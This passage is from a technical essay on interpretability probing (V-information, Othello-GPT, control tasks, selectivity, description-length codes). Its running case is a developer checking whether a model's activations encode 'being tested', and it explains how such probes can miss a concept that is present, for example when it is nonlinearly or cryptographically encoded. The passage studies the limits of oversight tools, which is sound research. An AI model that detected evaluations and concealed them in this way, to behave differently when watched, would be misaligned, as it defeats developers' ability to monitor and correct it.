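| | Real conversation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 | 1 |
| Other topics | 2 | 3 |

The average is 1.5 for both tests and real conversations, so a linear probe trained on all the data learns nothing. Within each topic, though, the coordinate separates the two perfectly. He et al. found this pattern in chest X-rays. They erased information about whether a chest tube was present from model representations that also had to support the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. A probe trained on the erased representations predicted the tube less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that no eraser can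 avoid the problem completely when the concept and the task are correlated, because removing the concept's linear signal both overall and within each group also removes the linear signal for the task.

### Readers outside the family

A guarantee for linear probes does not extend to nonlinear ones, as the XOR example shows. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between families of neural networks. On three datasets from fairness research, they trained features so that one family could not use them to predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, but other families often still could.

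Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can close this gap in general. They conjecture that it is intractable to hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could encode the concept cryptographically, so that even finding it would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

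A linear classifier trained for some other task can recover a concept that linear probes cannot. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a representation guarded if its usable information about the concept, measured as V-information, is below some small ε. But they proved that if the later classifier has only two possible outputs, the usable information in its output also stays below ε. The proof covers a simplified family of probes that can output only two probability values.

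The guarantee fails with more than two outputs. Their example is XOR again, with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and diagonally opposite clusters sharing a label. A linear classifier can be trained, without using the label, to name the quadrant by choosing the highest of four scores, computed with the weight vectors (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1). A second linear classifier given only the quadrant's name can then predict the label perfectly, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation.

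According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the softmax that turns a language model's raw output scores into probabilities can bring back a linearly erased concept. The raw scores themselves cannot encode the concept because the output layer is linear, and earlier work had assumed that this ruled out recovery. Linearly erasing the concept of being tested from a layer therefore does not prove to a developer that the model's next word is independent of whether it is being tested.

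### Othello: a failing probe and a new set of labels

The best-known case of a linear probe's failure being misleading involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without ever showing it the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but small neural networks did well, so Othello-GPT appeared to encode the board nonlinearly.

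Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels. Where Li and colleagues had asked whether a piece was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracies over all layers were:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
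|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the mine/yours encoding, with linear probe accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

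The old labels failed for the same reason as XOR. Players alternate, so a piece that is "mine" is black on one move and white on the next. To get the colour, a probe has to compute the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. If the network encodes owner and turn as two separate directions that add up, black and white pieces have nearly the same average activations. This would also explain the 75% accuracy, because about half the squares are occupied on average, and a probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time.

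Nanda and colleagues checked that the network relied on the new labels. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a piece, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The original linear result correctly showed that linear probes can extract little about colour from these activations. It would have been wrong to conclude that the network had no linear representation of the board, because the network represented the same board in different terms. An absence claim therefore depends on the label as much as on the probe family. "Test" and "real conversation" are the developer's categories, and the network may represent something slightly different, such as whether anyone will act on its answer. A linear probe for the developer's label could then fail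 for the same reason as the colour probe.

### Larger families make absence claims stronger

Suppose one family of probes contains another, as two-layer networks contain linear classifiers. Write V for the smaller family and U for the larger. The best probe in U does at least as well as the best in V, so H_U(T|R) ≤ H_V(T|R). If both families also contain every constant prediction, then the uncertainty before seeing the representation is the ordinary entropy H(T) for both, and it follows that

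I_V(R→T) ≤ I_U(R→T) ≤ I(T;R)

Optional ignorance does not guarantee the condition about constants. Suppose a family's probes can output only "90% test" or "10% test", and the activations reveal the label perfectly. With balanced labels, the lowest average loss is 1.74 bits without the activations and 0.15 bits with them. The usable information is therefore 1.59 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in the label. Adding a probe that always outputs "50% test" makes the family larger but reduces the usable information to 0.85 bits, because it lowers the loss without the activations to 1 bit. Logistic regression with an intercept avoids this problem because it can output any constant probability strictly between 0 and 1.

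Among families that do contain all constants, if a linear probe can extract the concept, every larger family can too. Success with a small family is therefore the stronger result, since a large neural network that succeeds may have computed much of the concept itself. Failure is more informative with a large family. If no two-layer network can extract the concept, no linear probe can either, but a two-layer network might still succeed when every linear probe fails.

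Researchers have good reasons to prefer simple probes, because a success with one is easier to interpret, but a simple probe's failure provides the least evidence that the concept is absent. The developer could strengthen the absence claim by testing larger families of probes, but only up to a point, because a family that includes the procedure "recover the prompt from the activations, then read it" will detect any test that is recognizable from its text. The claim is therefore meaningful only for a named family, and the choice of family depends on which reader the developer is worried about. One natural candidate is the rest of the model.

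Comparisons between models also depend on the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can look different to a rigid reader but identical to a more flexible one. If a linear probe works before a round of safety training and fails afterwards, the concept may be gone, or it may still be present in a form that the probe can't extract.

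Hewitt considers an objection to all definitions of this kind, which is that they seem to imply that a network gains usable information when someone invents a better probe. One could accept this, since the definition depends on the reader. Hewitt's alternative is that the better probe existed before anyone knew about it, so the information was always extractable and researchers only ever have a lower bound on it. This answer seems more sensible for safety work, where the reader of concern may be better at extracting information than the developer.

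### What a finite experiment can establish

V-information is defined through the best probe in the family and the whole population of inputs, but an experimenter has one trained probe q and a finite sample. As with mutual information, the probe's loss gives only a lower bound:

I_V(R→T) ≥ H_V(T) − H_q(T|R)

A failed probe therefore leaves open how much usable information there is.

People often try to improve on a single probe family by adding a second. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal which ingredients it will leave out when it writes a recipe. The paper compares linear probes with small neural networks to distinguish absent information from information present in nonlinear form. At layer 8 both kinds of probe scored 77.4%, no better than the baseline, which by the paper's logic would suggest absence. But when asked directly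 what it would leave out, the model was 87.8% accurate, better than any probe at any layer, so it could work out something that both probe families had failed to extract. The probes had trained on only 900 dishes, and the model could apply all its layers to the question.

To get an upper bound, an experimenter has to rule out every probe in the family at once, including those that training never reached. Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind. Let Î_V be the usable information computed on the sample itself, which is the loss of the best constant prediction on the N examples minus the loss of the best probe on the same examples. Suppose that all log-probabilities in the family lie between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

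|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·Rad + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels on N examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Even without this term the bound is loose. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and a balanced yes-or-no label has 0.69 nats of entropy. Let B be 5 nats, which means that no probe ever gives a label less than about a 0.7% chance. Take 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.05, for a confidence of 90%. The second term is

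2 × 5 × √(2 × 3.00 / 10,000) ≈ 0.25 nats

or about 0.35 bits. That is enough room for a calibrated probe that is right about 83% of the time. To bring the term down to 0.01 nats, the developer would need about 6 million conversations, and 0.01 nats still leaves room for a probe that is right 57% of the time.

With fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so Î_V comes out close to 1 bit whatever the true value is, and the upper bound is useless. The developer needs either many more prompts than dimensions or a probe family with tight limits on the size of its weights. Limiting the weights weakens the absence claim, because the claim then covers fewer probes.

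Xu and colleagues' bound covers the worst case over all distributions of activations and labels, and the actual error is usually much smaller. So failing to certify absence with 10,000 conversations is not evidence that the concept is present. The held-out loss of a single trained probe is an average, and if the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 nat, its standard error with 10,000 examples is 0.01 nats, though that precision applies only to that probe.

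The bound also assumes that the experimenter has found the best probe for the sample. This is reasonable for logistic regression, because the loss is convex and ordinary optimizers get close to the minimum, but neural network training has no such guarantee. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which measures usable information with language models as the readers, explicitly assumes that the trained model is the best in its family. If training fails to find the best probe, Î_V is too low, and an absence claim based on it is too strong.

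### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

V-information measures how much a reader's predictions improve, but not how much the reader has to learn to make them. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a pair of measures that keeps the two apart. Their observer is a program P with a time limit, here written τ. Among all programs fast enough, they pick the one that minimizes

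|P| + E[−log₂ P(T|R)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and T and R now stand for the labels and representations of a whole dataset. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_τ(T|R), and it measures the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_τ(T|R), which measures what still looks random.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost immediately, so entropy (apparent randomness) and epiplexity (structure) were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, which gives high entropy and hardly any epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling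 as training continued, and both entropy and epiplexity were substantial. In all three cases the starting row determines the final row, so a reader with unlimited computation could predict it with certainty.

Estimated epiplexity does not always rise with computing time. With enough computation, a model that worked through the intermediate steps of rule 54 suddenly did better than one that predicted the final row directly, and its estimated epiplexity dropped. It had probably learned the short exact rule instead of a long list of approximate patterns. A low value can therefore mean either that the observer has modeled the data very well or that it has learned nothing, and the entropy is needed to tell which.

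Estimating these quantities takes some work because nobody can search through all programs. The simplest method measures the area under a model's training loss curve and above its final loss. Finzi and colleagues call this a heuristic, and also give a more rigorous method that is typically two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides the quickly computed signal for each batch of data needed to train a network on epiplexity directly.

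Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to choose training data, but the version with labels and representations also describes a probing experiment. When a probe fails because the label is missing, the best program is a very short one that always guesses, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is at its maximum. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the same epiplexity and entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time, even though a short seed determines all of it. If a network had encrypted the label in its activations with a strong cipher, the developer would get the same two numbers as for an absent label, and no other test within the same time limit could tell them apart.

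## Control tasks and probe selectivity

Even if the developer's probe had been right 97% of the time instead of 50%, that would not by itself show that the network represents the concept of being tested. A flexible probe trained on enough examples can work out a concept for itself from a representation that merely preserves the text. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt points out that a neural network can learn to label a camera's photos without the camera having learned to classify images. Researchers therefore ask whether the probe has read the representation or just learned the task.

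### Accurate probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how well a probe can do on a network that has learned nothing. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Some they trained on tasks such as language modeling and translation, and others they left with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units then had to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the network's vector for that word. These are the accuracies for the first layer:

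| | All probe training data | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag, no network | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93.8% | 74.5% |
| Probe on a trained language model | 96.7% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within three points of the trained one. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from each vector and memorizing which tag went with which combination. So they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Memorizing combinations takes many examples, which would explain why the untrained network did so badly with 1% of the data.

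Random networks are still a common baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The p-value for each layer is (1 + k)/101, where k is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if k is four or less. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random copies. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies at predicting parts of speech.

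Much of the information about parts of speech is already linearly available in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack it. The same is true of geography. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variance in their latitude and longitude. A tie with a random network therefore shows only that training has not made the concept noticeably easier for this probe to extract.

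### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. Their control task gives every distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. They illustrate it with two short sentences:

| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | adverb | punctuation |
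| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| **Sentence 2** | **The** | **dog** | **ran** | **after** | **!** |
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | preposition | punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

Hewitt and Liang used 45 control labels, the same as the number of real tags, and drew them in roughly the proportions in which those tags occur. The language model cannot have learned which label goes with which word, because they assigned the labels after the model was trained. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's label. On words that never appeared in the probe's training data, its accuracy should be no better than guessing.

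The selectivity of a probe is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe predicts parts of speech well but is bad at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its success is more likely to reflect something about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. The probes trained on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text annotated for grammar. On ELMo's first layer they got:

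| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Part-of-speech tagging needed little of this extra flexibility, since a hidden layer of 10 units did almost as well as one of 1,000. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it slightly reduced the larger probe's selectivity.

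On a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly paired each distinct word with itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one large hidden layer scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%), so its selectivity was negative. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

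### Which layer knows more about parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that received the same word embeddings:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: accuracy | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
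| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use it as a shortcut. This would explain the higher accuracy even if the first layer doesn't represent parts of speech better.

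On part-of-speech tagging, the hidden-layer probe scored 97.1% with the untrained network and 97.0% with ELMo's second layer. On the control task, it scored 95.5% with the untrained network and only 88.2% with the second layer. The second layer gave the probe poorer access to word identity but about the same tagging accuracy, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe used something ELMo had learned. Someone who looked only at tagging accuracy might conclude that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

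The inference is plausible but indirect. Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorize when memorization is the only way to do the task, and a probe that can memorize word labels may not rely on memorization when the representation contains more useful information. Hewitt's post is suitably cautious about the comparison between the two trained layers, and concludes that the results reopen the question without settling it.

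### Is there a difference between reading and learning?

Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between reading the representation and learning the task "a false dichotomy". They argued that a probe learns the task by approximating the true probability of each label given the representation. A closer approximation also gives a more accurate estimate of the mutual information, so they saw no reason to restrict the probe's complexity.

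They also object to the control task, which gives each word a single fixed label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in real English. The ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the label a word had in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.85 ≈ 97.5%. Maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at imitating this table. They question why researchers should penalize memorization when learning a language involves memorizing so many words.

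Hewitt and Liang could accept the point about the lookup table, because they designed the control task to be solvable only by memorizing. The question about memorization is harder to answer, because a probe that cannot memorize words is at a disadvantage on the real task too. In Zhang and Bowman's table, a word's most common tag is right about 90% of the time.

The best reply is that probing measures how easily a probe can extract information, which Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge may be what interests Hewitt and Liang. For a system with limited capacity, reading a label from a representation is different from computing it. If a probe with 10 hidden units performs as well as one with 1,000, extracting the label takes less computation than if the larger probe were needed. Description length, another measure from the same period, extends this idea by including the probe's own complexity,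 measured in bits.

Ease of extraction differs from probe simplicity. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 marking the word's identity and zeros everywhere else. Judged only by the simplest probes, one-hot vectors appeared to encode more grammar than BERT, because these probes can use little beyond word identity, which one-hot vectors provide most directly. The paper calls this "a nonsensical result". In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fixed word embeddings gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity measured for linear probes.

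"Pareto Probing" proposes reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and using harder tasks. When the probe had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of entire sentences, BERT did clearly better than fixed word embeddings in four of the five languages, an advantage that the easier task had hidden.

### Are the two criteria really equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rearranged Pimentel and colleagues' formula for a probe's cross-entropy:

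H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

where KL is the penalty for imperfect probabilities. Since H(T) is fixed, a low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well and made KL small. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the dichotomy is valid after all.

They then compared selectivity with gain, the criterion Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, which compares the representation with a deliberately impoverished version of it. If both use cross-entropy, each criterion has an error of the form

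KL (real task) − KL (control)

apart from terms that do not depend on the representation. Under ideal randomization, then, the two should favour the same probes.

The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the labels depend on the words once the experimenter has drawn the labels. If the labels were independent of ELMo's vectors, no probe could have predicted 92.8% of them. The proof applies more naturally to labels shuffled without regard to the word.

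The experiments also give only weak evidence that selectivity and gain agree. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the criteria as highly correlated because these values are similar to those they got by switching a single criterion between accuracy and cross-entropy, but those correlations were also low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. In practice, the choice of criterion matters a great deal, and so does the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy.

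### Shuffled labels are a different test

Many current studies cite Hewitt and Liang but run a different control, shuffling the labels among individual examples. Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring each word to keep the same label. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, also uses the term for permuted labels and states that accuracy on held-out data should stay at chance.

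When labels are shuffled example by example, any probe's test accuracy should stay at chance, because nothing it memorizes in training helps with the test examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models classified the state of the evidence a model had been given into three categories. They were right 69% to 91% of the time with real labels and 33% with shuffled ones. A higher score on shuffled labels would have pointed to a mistake in the experiment. But a probe a thousand times larger should also have scored 33%, so the result does not measure the probe's capacity to memorize. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its own shuffled control more precisely, as a test of whether performance depends on the link between labels and representations.

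A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense needs a feature that recurs in the test data and that the probe might use as a shortcut. Hewitt and Liang used the word itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead uses the position of a state within a model's written reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that a probe can learn each position's success rate but not which questions succeed. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

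*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which also preserves any pattern due to position. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stayed at 50% accuracy while the real ones reached almost 100%.

A different precaution is to prevent memorized labels from helping the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the letter-counting study, does this by using no word in both the probe's training data and its test data. The paper argues that control tasks then no longer apply. This is right, because a probe would have to guess the control label of every test word.

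### Low selectivity is not absence

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Measuring it keeps researchers from crediting a network with something the probe learned by itself. A developer whose probe scores 50% has the opposite problem, because the network may encode information that the probe failed to find. The developer can't tell from selectivity whether a better probe would succeed.

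Choosing the probe by its selectivity can even make a false claim of absence more likely, because the usual way to raise selectivity is to make the probe smaller or restrict its weights. Suppose the developer tries two probes, with a control task that gives each system prompt a random label:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted linear | 52% | 50% | 2 |
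| Two-layer network | 90% | 93% | −3 |

The linear probe is more selective, but it has found almost nothing. The larger probe might have reached 90% by memorizing its training examples, which the developer can check by testing it on system prompts that were not among them. If it still does well, the concept was extractable and the more selective probe missed it.

Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this trade-off in their grammatical dependency task. Their simplest probe, a bilinear one, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. They concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function, and that a less selective probe is sometimes better.

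Low selectivity can also result from high accuracy on the control task, which is evidence that the representation encodes word identity. If a probe recovers 92.8% of arbitrary word labels from ELMo's first layer, that layer still encodes which word is which in a form that a small network can read. The same kind of probe could therefore learn any other property that depends only on the word, given enough examples of each word. This inference does not extend to properties of the whole conversation, such as whether it is a test.

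*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses low selectivity to argue for absence. The paper probes vision-language models for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions, and gives each question a random answer as a control. At the position where the models feed their internal vectors back into themselves, selectivity was below 10 points, and the paper concludes that this position carries no answer-specific structure. But the control answers are uniform, while the real answers are unbalanced, with A correct for 71 of the 191 questions. A probe that always answered A would be right 37% of the time on the real task and about 25% on the control, so its selectivity would be about 12 points, higher than the paper's probe achieved. The paper's probe seems to have learned nothing at this position, but with so few questions, that is weak evidence that the information is absent.

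In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether Gemma-4-31B's activations just before it chose between two branches of a small graph encoded the branch it did not take. The graph was described in the prompt. For each pair of related graphs, a probe had to identify a state on the untaken branch from six candidates and get both graphs right. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with the 2.8% expected from independent random guesses. A control probe trained on permuted targets also scored 2.0%, while a simple predictor based on the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%.

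The real probe matched the permuted control, which shows that it had learned nothing that carried over to new graphs. This would happen whether the activations lacked the information or the probe could not read it. Sion then found that the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even states named explicitly in the prompt. Sion therefore treated the result as a failure of the measurement and did not claim that the model did not represent the other branch.

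## Description length: how much effort extraction takes

Selectivity compares two accuracies, but accuracy doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed to reach it. One probe may reach 97% by learning a simple rule from a few hundred examples, while another may reach it by memorizing the tags of thousands of words. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that distinguishes such probes: the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe itself.

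### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Alice has the activations for 1,000 conversations and labels marking which conversations are tests. Bob has the same activations in the same order, but no labels. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

Suppose for a moment that both of them have the same trained probe p. Information theory gives a code in which a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the whole message costs

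L_p = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ|rᵢ)

This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the examples instead of averaged. A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 90%, and 3.3 bits if the probe gave it 10%.

But Bob does not have the probe, so the message length has to account for it. Otherwise, Alice could use a large probe that memorized all 1,000 labels and send them inside its weights without counting them. Voita and Titov use two codes that account for the probe. One counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the other gets longer the more examples the probe needs to learn from.

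Alice can also encode the labels without using the activations. With K possible labels, a uniform code uses log₂ K bits per label. A code based on how common each label is uses H(T) bits per label on average, which is less if the labels are unbalanced. Voita and Titov show that, compared with this class-frequency code, using the activations saves on average at most the mutual information between labels and activations.

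### The variational code: paying for the weights

Alice could send the probe's weights and then the labels. If she and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights and round each of the m weights to a precision ε, sending the weights θ takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. For a neural network this is very wasteful, because most weights don't need to be exact. A probe with a weight of 0.52 instead of 0.5 will usually make almost the same predictions.

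The variational code takes advantage of this. Alice chooses a distribution β over weights, wide where precision doesn't matter, and sends a random draw from it. The draw costs −log₂ α(θ) bits, apart from the rounding. But she can use some other message for Bob to make the "random" choice. Once Bob has the labels he can reconstruct β and read that message back out of the draw, which refunds −log₂ β(θ) bits. Information theorists call this the bits-back argument. The rounding terms cancel, and the average cost is

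L_var = E[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ|rᵢ)]
= KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ|rᵢ)]

where E averages over draws from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α) is the price of the probe, and the rest is the price of the labels. Training minimizes the sum.

Suppose a weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding the weight takes 3.3 bits if the probe needs it to be 1 give or take 0.1, but 1.2 bits if give or take 0.5 is good enough. A weight whose distribution β is the same as the prior takes no bits, and the probe can do without it. Voita and Titov's method also prunes whole neurons during training, so it shows how large a probe the task needs.

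### The online code: paying for the examples

In the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and on how to divide the data into blocks, and Alice never sends any weights.

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
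4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_S, and θ_j are the weights after training on the first n_j labels, the total is

L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_j Σ_{i in block j+1} log₂ p_{θ_j}(tᵢ|rᵢ)

with j running from 1 to S − 1. Each probe predicts labels that it has not yet trained on, so memorizing earlier labels only helps if it also helps with the next ones.

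Suppose the developer compares layers 10 and 20 on 1,000 balanced conversations, with blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000:

| Labels sent | Layer 20: bits per label | Layer 20: cost | Layer 10: bits per label | Layer 10: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 250 | | 500 |

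In the last block, a calibrated probe would be right about 98.7% of the time at layer 20 and 96.9% at layer 10. These accuracies are similar, but layer 10 needs twice as many bits because the probe took longer to learn from it.

Online coding doesn't transmit the probe's weights, but Voita and Titov show how to calculate how many bits of the total are due to the probe. They take the online total and subtract the bits needed to encode the labels with the fully trained probe. If the losses stop improving after 400 examples, the labels alone take 100 bits at layer 20 and 200 at layer 10, which leaves 150 and 300 bits for the probe.

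### What the codes found in ELMo

Voita and Titov returned to the part-of-speech data that Hewitt and Liang had used, with 950,028 training words. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. A uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. In the table, each pair gives the real task first and then the control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag:

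| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random control tags are less than six points apart, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to send with either code. On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, but the control tags still require a longer code.

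Some of the control task's extra bits go to describing a larger probe. After training and pruning on layer 1, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for real parts of speech, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that a small probe was enough, whereas here training determines the size.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings on the embeddings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the real task had the shorter code in all ten. Changing the random seed swapped the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

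Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. When labelling the phrases of a sentence, probes on layer 1 scored 86.4% for the trained network and 77.6% for the random one. The difference was much clearer in the length of the online codes, which was 570 kilobits for the trained network and 1,081 for the random one.

However, the two codes do not always agree. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer for trained ELMo (56.8 kilobits) than for the random version (54.3). The online code was shorter for trained ELMo (55 kilobits) than for the random version (65). Differences of a few percent therefore probably depend on the choice of code.

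Measuring description length doesn't require deciding whether a probe reads a label or learns it, because the code length includes whatever the probe has to learn. A long code doesn't mean the concept is missing, since the control tags have a long code and can still be recovered perfectly from a vector that identifies the word.

### Rankings that change with more data

Voita and Titov varied the probe and the seed, but not the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that dataset size can affect how representations rank. They plot a probe's loss L(n) on new data against the number n of training examples. Ordinary probing measures the height of this curve at one n, and mutual information corresponds to the height it approaches as n grows, if the probe is flexible enough. The online code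 measures the area under the curve from 0 to n. If the curves for two representations cross, the ranking can change with the n chosen.

Their example uses parity. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a secret string s selects some of them. The label is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The two representations are the label, flipped with probability α, and the raw string x.

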